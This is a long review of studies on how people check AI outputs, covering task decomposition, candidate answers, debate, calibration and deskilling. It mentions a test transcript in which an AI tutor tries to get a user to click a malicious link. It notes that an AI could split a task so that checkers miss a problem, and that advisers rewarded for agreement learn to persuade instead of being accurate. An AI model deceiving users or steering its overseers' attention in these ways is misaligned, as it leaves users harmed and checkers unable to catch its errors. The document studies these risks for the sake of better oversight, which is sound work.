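A checker who can't answer a whole question may be able to answer part of it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, nine on average, and propose an answer to each. People had to answer the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

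Splitting a question into parts worked best when the parts were separate facts that people could look up. For example, one question asked for a politician who had joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. This could be split into finding each date and then matching them. People using the method answered 11 of 20 factual questions correctly, compared with 9 for unassisted people and 6 for the AI alone. On 16 questions about long stories, they got 10 right, the same as the AI alone, while unassisted people got 6.

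The method got all 17 deception questions in the test wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to notice that it was. The method also got only one of 12 graduate-level science questions right, while unassisted people got six. Many of the science questions required considering several constraints together.

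The samples are tiny, but the gardening example shows that this kind of help can fail however good the checkers are, because whoever divides up a task decides what they will think about. GPT-5-mini apparently caused this failure by accident, but an AI could do the same deliberately to hide something.

Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model, this time Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall aim and explain how each part served it. The model also filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit them. It filled in 96% of the answers to questions about different cultures, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People were supposed to contribute what the model didn't know, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

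### The effect on the opportunity

In both of Shi and colleagues' experiments, AI assistance hardly changed overall accuracy. Committees of three raters scored 62.5% unassisted, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But assisted committees were much worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

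The opportunity (O) is the AI's error rate multiplied by people's accuracy on its errors. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the fall changes the opportunity as follows:

- Without assistance: 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7%
- With candidate answers: 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1%

People also became more accurate on the questions the AI got right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with subtasks. This reduces the risk (R). The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

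| | Opportunity | Risk | People | AI | Perfect routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, unassisted people | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% | 65.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini, unassisted people | 13.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemini, subtasks | 8.0% | 6.9% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 71.4% |

With subtasks, people became slightly more accurate than the AI, so a company that planned to use their answers for everything would be a little better off. But the best result any router could achieve fell by about five points, because people and the AI now made more of the same mistakes. With candidate answers, the company would do worse whether it used people's answers for everything or used a router.

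Shi and colleagues used a router to combine Sonnet's answers with those of individual raters. The combination was still 7.2 points less accurate on the questions Sonnet got wrong when the raters had seen candidate answers. Most of the gain from showing them those answers disappeared on the questions Sonnet got right, because the router was already using Sonnet's answer on most of them.

Such losses matter most where an error could cause harm. Unassisted committees correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans for household robots. The rate fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on the safe plans rose.

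The comparison is observational, so it can't show that assistance caused the fall. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, with different people in each, and have no record of assigning people at random. All the unassisted ratings for the 640 robot plans came from only 11 people, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for subtasks. A few unusually careful people among those 11 could explain part of the difference.

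The advice raters saw was also sometimes worse than the answers the researchers compared it with, because on two sets of factual questions the assistants couldn't search the web, while the models that supplied the AI's answers could. Results varied a lot between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On one of the factual sets, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers, while on 120 questions about bias and fairness it rose by more than 30 points with either method.

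Still, performance fell sharply where the AI was wrong, and it did so with two models and two methods. This also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that seeing the AI's verdicts and reasoning made raters worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. A randomised experiment might find a smaller effect, but a developer shouldn't assume it would find none.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can rely on advice. In the simplest version, people make their own decision first. For example, a reviewer reads a transcript, marks it as suspicious or innocent, and only then sees the AI's verdict. If the two disagree, the reviewer has to decide whether the AI has given a good enough reason to change the answer.

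Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), reported that methods such as having people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues suggest that showing raters evidence without a verdict works similarly, since they have to reach their own conclusion. Shi and colleagues see deciding first as a promising change to their own methods, and recommend testing it on errors the AI makes with high confidence.

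Deciding first also preserves the reviewer's unassisted answer, which is useful to anyone who combines human and machine judgements. If the reviewer marks a transcript as suspicious and then gives in to the AI, the company still has a record of the first answer. It can send such cases to a second reviewer, or learn over time when first answers are better than revised ones. In the terms of the table above, the company's records would keep the full 12.7% opportunity even if the revised answers contained only 7.1%. The first answers would have to be honest attempts, though, and someone who knows that advice is coming might guess and wait for it.

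People can also rely too little on the AI. Xu and colleagues found that on some questions people gave a wrong answer despite seeing a correct suggestion, apparently because they had already formed a strong opinion while reading. Making people commit to an answer could strengthen that tendency. It also takes time on every case, including the many where the AI is right, so it makes more sense for deciding whether to release a model than for checking 25 sentences an hour.

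### Critiques and debates

A critique lists possible faults in a piece of work, and the checker decides which are real. This suits long outputs, such as computer programs, where finding a fault may take an hour and confirming it a minute. An AI critic that reports more possible faults will probably catch more real ones but may also invent more, so its developer has to choose how much time checkers should spend on false alarms.

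The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). According to Shi and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT helped individual people perform better, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

A single AI adviser can be wrong or dishonest. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can follow an argument about a question too hard to answer directly. For example, if one AI claims that a program is safe and the other points to a line that sends passwords to a stranger, the judge only has to check that line instead of the whole program. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

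Experiments with debate between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. Otherwise, judges benefited little, and further rounds of argument didn't help.

Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in which raters saw two full fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, and neither side could reply. These raters were 64.9% accurate, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance. They did no worse than unassisted raters when the AI's verdict was wrong, so seeing both sides seems to have prevented over-reliance. But they also did no better when the verdict was right.

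That may be what happened, since raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest form of assistance. The debaters were also at a disadvantage because nobody had trained the model to argue for both answers. Raters could also search the web themselves, so the debaters had few facts that a rater couldn't find. The earlier evidence suggests that debate helps least in this situation. The experiment is a reason not to give a hurried fact-checker two long arguments, but it is much weaker evidence about debates between trained debaters over work that the judge couldn't otherwise assess.

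### Advisers that learn to persuade

Any assistance that includes an argument becomes riskier as AI gets better at persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Asking for money is different from advising a fact-checker, but the result makes it hard to assume that a careful person will notice when an AI is arguing for something false.

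This matters for how developers train advisers. A developer might reward an assistant whenever the checker agrees with it, because agreement is easy to record. The adoption rates that Xu and colleagues measured show what is wrong with this. If people adopt right suggestions 77% of the time and wrong ones 61% of the time, an adviser that is right in 80% of cases gets agreement in 73.8%:

0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 61% = 73.8%

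If the adviser's errors were halved, raising its accuracy to 90%, agreement would rise to only 75.4%. If its suggestions were instead made slightly more convincing, so that people adopted both correct and incorrect ones five percentage points more often, agreement would rise to 78.8% without any errors being corrected. Training on this reward would therefore favour persuasion over accuracy, even if nobody intended it and the adviser had no aims of its own.

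Debate could limit the damage if both sides were equally persuasive, since neither could then win on style alone. It would help less if the side with the false answer could use arguments that sound better than the truth. An assistant that can only quote evidence has fewer ways to persuade, but it can still mislead by quoting selectively. If it showed only the 58.8 mg for strawberries, checkers would get the same impression as from a misleading explanation.

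A better reward for training an AI adviser would depend on whether the checker reaches the right answer, with extra credit for helping the checker find an AI's mistake. The developer could calculate this reward only on cases with known answers, including cases with planted errors. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI becomes more capable than the experts who provide them. The developer would then have the least data for training advisers on the questions where checkers most need help.

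## Whether people who use AI stay well calibrated

A checker misled by an AI does less harm if she knows she might be wrong, because she can pass the case to someone else. Whether she knows this depends on her calibration. AI assistance could improve her calibration by giving her good grounds for confidence, or damage it by making her sure of answers she hasn't really checked.

Suppose a reviewer uses an AI assistant to check 50 statements. Afterwards she believes she judged 45 of them correctly, that the assistant is right nine times in ten, and that it saved her an hour. Any of these beliefs could be wrong while the others are right. If she overestimates her own score, she will refer too few cases to a colleague. If she overestimates the assistant, she will accept advice she should have rejected. If she overestimates the time it saved, she will keep using it for work she could do faster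 alone.

### Judging one's own performance

According to Koch's summary, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested 246 people and then another 452 on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people who could use a language model scored about 3 points above the norm for the test, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points on average. The weakest performers typically overestimate themselves most, but with the AI this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared.

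People often overestimate themselves on such tests without any AI, so the AI may not have caused the whole 4-point overestimate. It is safer to conclude that the AI raised people's scores but did not make them good at estimating those scores.

Working with AI doesn't always lead to overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average they guessed too low, by 0.93 points in the group that had no AI and by 0.53 in the group that had ordinary AI assistance. The differences between the study's five groups were not significant. People in Fernandes and colleagues' study were instead rating work that an AI had helped them do, which may be easier to overrate.

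In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a more open-ended task. They asked crowd workers in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and offered them a plan from ChatGPT with one key step removed. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to look at the AI's plan. Those with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to ask for it. In the second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the plan, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

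Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, since people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information, even though the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. Their plans probably looked complete to them because they were long.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted 93% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. According to gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, participants were accurate 45.8% of the time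 without AI, 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the AI raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even when its answers were wrong.

These numbers fit together only if people often answered without consulting the AI. If everyone had looked at its correct answers and accepted 93% of them, accuracy would have been at least 93%, not 71.0%. Let *c* be the share of problems on which people consulted the AI, and assume that they scored their usual 45.8% on the rest:

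- When the AI was right: 93*c* + 45.8(1 − *c*) = 71.0, so *c* is about 53%.
- When the AI was wrong: 20*c* + 45.8(1 − *c*) = 31.5, so *c* is about 55%.

The two estimates agree well and imply that people who consulted a faulty AI were right at most about 20% of the time. The overall figure of 31.5% therefore understates the harm to those who looked at its answer.

Whether these participants became more overconfident on average depends on how often the AI was right. If it was right half the time, their accuracy would have risen by about 5 points while their confidence rose by 12. If it was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by 17 points, more than their confidence did. The two increases would be equal if the AI was right about 66% of the time. Experimenters who plant many errors are therefore more likely to find overconfidence than those who plant few. However often the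 AI is right, people who become more confident in wrong answers give a colleague less help in finding those answers.

People's confidence in their own judgements can also follow the confidence that an AI expresses. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which this happened, and people's confidence stayed high after the AI was gone. But overconfident people sometimes rely on AI too little. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch also summarises, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice that they should have accepted.

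### When accuracy rises and calibration gets worse

An invented example shows when this matters to a checker. A reviewer judges 100 statements and gives her confidence in each verdict. A second reviewer checks every verdict below 80% confidence and corrects any mistakes. The table shows the first reviewer working alone, then two ways an AI assistant might change her work.

| | Verdicts and stated confidence | Right before second review | Verdicts reviewed again | Errors left |
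| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 50 at 90% (45 right), 50 at 50% (25 right) | 70 | 50 | 5 |
| AI makes her sure of nearly everything | 90 at 90% (74 right), 10 at 50% (6 right) | 80 | 10 | 16 |
| AI raises her confidence across the board | 50 at 95% (48 right), 50 at 85% (32 right) | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Without assistance, she is perfectly calibrated. Either kind of assistance makes her more accurate but less well calibrated. More errors then remain after the second review, because the company uses her confidence to decide what to check again. If the company used her verdicts without a second review, assistance would reduce errors from 30 to 20.

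The company can easily fix the problem in the last row by raising the threshold from 80% to 90%, because the first reviewer's confidence still separates good verdicts from bad ones. This sends 50 verdicts to the second reviewer and leaves 2 errors. No threshold works as well in the middle row, because 16 of the 20 errors have the same 90% confidence as 74 right answers. If the second reviewer checked all 10 doubtful verdicts and 40 of the others at random, about 9 errors would remain, compared with 5 when the first reviewer worked alone.

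A company that chose between these assistants by average calibration error would pick the more harmful one, because the error is 0.08 in the middle row and 0.11 in the last. AUROC, the measure of discrimination, falls from 0.74 to 0.56 in the middle row but is 0.75 in the last. A company testing an assistant should therefore record how confident its reviewers are in their wrong verdicts as well as their average confidence.

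### Judging how good the AI is

A reviewer who notices that her AI assistant has become unreliable can stop trusting it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical professionals would notice such a change. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and only 11 were experienced doctors.

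Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had chosen its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

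Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have agreed with it 42% of the time. Someone who realised it was always wrong could have scored 100% by always giving the opposite answer. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

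Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. They rated it after every fifth recording, so they had regular chances to reconsider it.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing. This made no difference to accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52% and the group that saw the advice first scored 65%, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance.

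Participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, even in the last block with its mismatched displays, so neither fatigue nor harder recordings can easily explain the fall in final accuracy. Final accuracy fell mostly because people changed their minds after seeing the AI's advice. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed with them, though they say this needs further testing.

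The result is discouraging for a company that relies on cognitive forcing, but it isn't decisive. Participants classified sounds without examining a patient, and most AI systems don't fail so quickly or so completely. A slower failure would probably be harder to notice, but a real doctor would also have other information that might contradict the AI.

### Whether feedback makes the difference

Crowd workers did much better at judging an AI in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). In each trial, the 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than guessing only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each of the 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

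The researchers divided people into four groups and varied how the AI reported its confidence to each. The AI was right half the time for every group, and all four groups improved.

| AI's reported confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

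Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that a person gives it of being right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's surprise. In the group whose AI was overconfident, average trust started at 0.62, and a typical participant took a stated confidence of 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right. If such an answer was wrong, the surprise was 0.70. Multiplied by that group's learning rate of 0.46, this lowered trust by 0.32, so the participant took the next "60%" to mean only about 63%. By the end, they took it to mean about 32%. That was still too high, because the AI was right only about 1% of the time at that level,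 but it was low enough for people to reject most of those answers.

People adapted less well when higher confidence from the AI meant that it was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% were at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. They had started with the reasonable belief that a confident AI is more likely to be right, and many never learned that the opposite was true in this case.

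Feedback may well explain the difference between the two experiments. The crowd workers found out immediately whether the AI was right, while the published procedure for the heart-sound experiment doesn't mention telling participants the correct diagnosis. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors failed to learn even when they got feedback. The participants, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, were people on a paid-research website who said they were working doctors. Each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

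The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | AI's label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
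| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices shaped the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and would have seen about 19 recover. The same doctor treated about 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and would have seen about 12 recover. The recovery rate was the same, but a doctor who remembered the number of successes rather than the rate would have thought the label was right. The doctor also had only about three untreated "high sensitivity" patients to compare with the treated ones.

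So feedback alone can't explain the difference. Its form probably matters, because the crowd workers learnt directly whether each of the AI's answers was right, while the doctors had to infer this by comparing recovery rates across two labels and two treatment choices. The dots AI was also wrong half the time, which made its errors hard to miss, and nobody had told the crowd workers that it was accurate. Medical training doesn't seem to be the reason, since Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same mistake among ordinary internet users. A direct test would repeat the heart-sound experiment and give half the participants the correct diagnosis after each recording.

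Most oversight work is more like the doctors' task. A reviewer who approves a chatbot's answer may never hear that it was wrong. If a complaint arrives months later, she may not be able to tell whether the AI's advice, her own reading or a bad source caused the mistake.

### Judging how much the AI helped

To know how much an AI helped, people need to know how they would have done without it, which they never find out in ordinary use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how people did with and without AI, in three studies with 2,691 crowd workers recruited to represent American adults. The tasks took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message.

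One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to take half as long as it did. The 7.5 seconds they saved by using it could have been due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, using the AI took about 10 seconds longer than working alone. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than reading and using the answer. People copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions.

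People also underestimated how often they would use AI. One group said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but people who had the choice used it for 47%. On five of the tasks, including the sum, about 2% of people said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who had the choice did.

Experience with the AI made these beliefs about speed less accurate. In the last study, some people did two tasks with the AI and others did them alone, then everyone chose whether to use it on two easy tasks. Those who had started with the AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The session was short, so this may reflect momentum more than a lasting habit.

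The results for tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56 don't mean that AI saves no time on longer work, and a faster interface could remove much of the delay. But professionals made a similar mistake on longer tasks. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI slowed software developers down by 19%. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with 16 experienced developers on projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

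METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools probably did speed developers up, but METR thought its estimate of the effect was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. A developer who wrongly believed in 2025 that AI made her 20% faster might therefore be right a year later without having become any better at judging how AI affected her speed.

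The same problem affects accuracy. A fact-checker who agrees with an AI's correct verdict can't tell whether she would have reached it alone, so she may credit the AI with answers she already knew.

### Whether experts do better

The clearest evidence on whether experts resist bad advice comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

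| Radiologists' experience | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so an employer who tested them only with a reliable AI would have seen little reason to prefer the most experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as accurate as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, which is much worse than any AI a hospital would knowingly buy. If it had made fewer errors, the radiologists might have trusted it more, or they might have noticed an odd suggestion more quickly.

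In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no measurable difference, but the study had only 11 experienced doctors and could easily have missed one. The doctors who saw invented patients had more than ten years' experience on average, but none with the disease, which was also invented. Expertise seems most likely to help when it lets someone form an independent view of the case, as a radiologist can from a scan. It should help less when a person has to judge the AI from its track record, a skill most professional training doesn't teach.

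The developers in METR's study were also experts, and they worked on code they knew well, but they still didn't know how long each task would have taken without AI.

### Testing remedies

Some remedies try to make people think more about what they know. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested three: metacognitive feedback (feedback about how people monitor their own thinking), a reward for effort, and both together. The feedback reduced how much work people handed to the AI, but none of the remedies significantly improved people's predictions of their own scores. People underestimated their scores by 0.60 points with the feedback, 0.68 with the reward and 0.55 with both, compared with 0.53 with the AI alone. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in every group. A company could therefore make its reviewers depend less on an AI without improving their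 sense of when they are wrong.

Shaw and Nave varied time pressure and incentives, which changed how well people did overall, but faulty AI still lowered their accuracy under every condition. People deferred to AI more if they trusted it more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed thinking hard less. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy, but people still relied on AI too much.

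Koch reports that von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations helped people better judge what they knew and when to delegate, if the explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For example, a reviewer who had overlooked a date could see that the AI's verdict depended on it. Koch contrasts these with explanations that are merely fluent, which can make people feel that they have understood.

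Showing the AI's confidence helps only if people know what it means. The dots experiment suggests that people can learn to correct a consistent bias, but they might have to relearn this whenever an update changes how the AI reports its confidence. In the experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, immediate feedback reduced the influence of the AI's confidence on people's own, but did not remove it.

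Another idea is to intervene only when someone's behaviour suggests that they aren't checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people from two universities (average age 22) as they used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections of the chatbot's answer, while those who let fewer through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

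Some participants who accepted an error from the chatbot had hesitated first, but they asked the same chatbot a follow-up question and then adopted its answer. Software could offer an independent source when a user asks such a question. Liu and colleagues haven't tested such a tool, though, and professional reviewers may not behave like students doing short tasks.

An organisation can also audit an AI's accuracy instead of relying on reviewers to notice a decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor performance over many patients, since an individual doctor sees few cases and has little time. In their experiment, a simple audit would have revealed the fault by the second block. An AI that is really 96% accurate has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of making four or more mistakes in ten cases. Comparing the ten answers in that block with the correct diagnoses would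 therefore have given strong evidence of a fault. Twenty recordings later, most participants still hadn't noticed it. The audit needs correct answers from a source other than the AI, so it is easy when a later test settles the diagnosis but much harder when nobody can say what the right answer was.

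## How people keep the skill that checking requires

An organisation can audit its AI only if somebody knows the correct answers. For hard cases, that is usually someone who learned to do the work without the AI by doing it for years. Once AI does most of the work, fewer people get that experience.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate, and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. But an operator who has only watched for years may have lost much of the skill he once had. He changes a setting by too much and then overcorrects, and he can't tell whether the strange readings come from the original fault or from his own corrections.

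Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that people lose knowledge as well as physical skill without practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice does little good. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have.

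Routing creates similar conditions for people who check AI. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI judged the 85% of sentences it was most confident about, and people judged the rest. If a company worked this way for years, its checkers would see only the hardest sentences and miss the easier ones that might have taught them which sources to trust. Practice seems to matter, since more practised raters did better when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment.

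### Lost, unlearned and unused skills

A checker who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but not be using it. An employer could tell these apart by taking the AI away for a while.

| Problem | Cause | Results without AI | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost skill | Too little recent practice | Poor at first, then better with practice | Regular practice |
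| Unlearned skill | AI did the work during training | Poor, however hard the person tries | Proper training |
| Unused skill | The person leaves the effort to the AI | Good as soon as the person tries | Different incentives or a different order of work |

In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, many participants had the skill to answer correctly but gave up their correct first answers after seeing the AI's advice.

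### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the software was switched on or off at random by date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

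They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Showing that AI caused the fall is harder, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, but the reason for the examination was unknown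 for 37% of patients. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were highest at the start, which would happen if luck had contributed to those high rates.

Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the software couldn't make up for it. Or something other than AI may have reduced the number of adenomas found that winter, both with and without the software.

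Even if AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for people with decades of experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to leaving a skill unused than to losing it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected computer support.

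If the Polish doctors had stopped trying as hard, their results should recover once AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

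| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the analysis accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may be temporary.

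But the AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may have largely ignored it, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The study was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth, which would take their rate from 28.3% to about 23.1%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came, on average, almost two years after their first ones in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden any loss of skill.

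A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, ran for three years at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept their improvement when they worked without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Okumura and colleagues are more cautious in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), because the doctors moved between rooms with and without AI throughout the study, which makes it hard to separate the software's direct effect from skills that doctors picked up by using it.

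The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill. Together, these studies give more reason to worry about how much effort doctors put into looking on days without AI than about whether they still have the skill.

### Learning with the answer at hand

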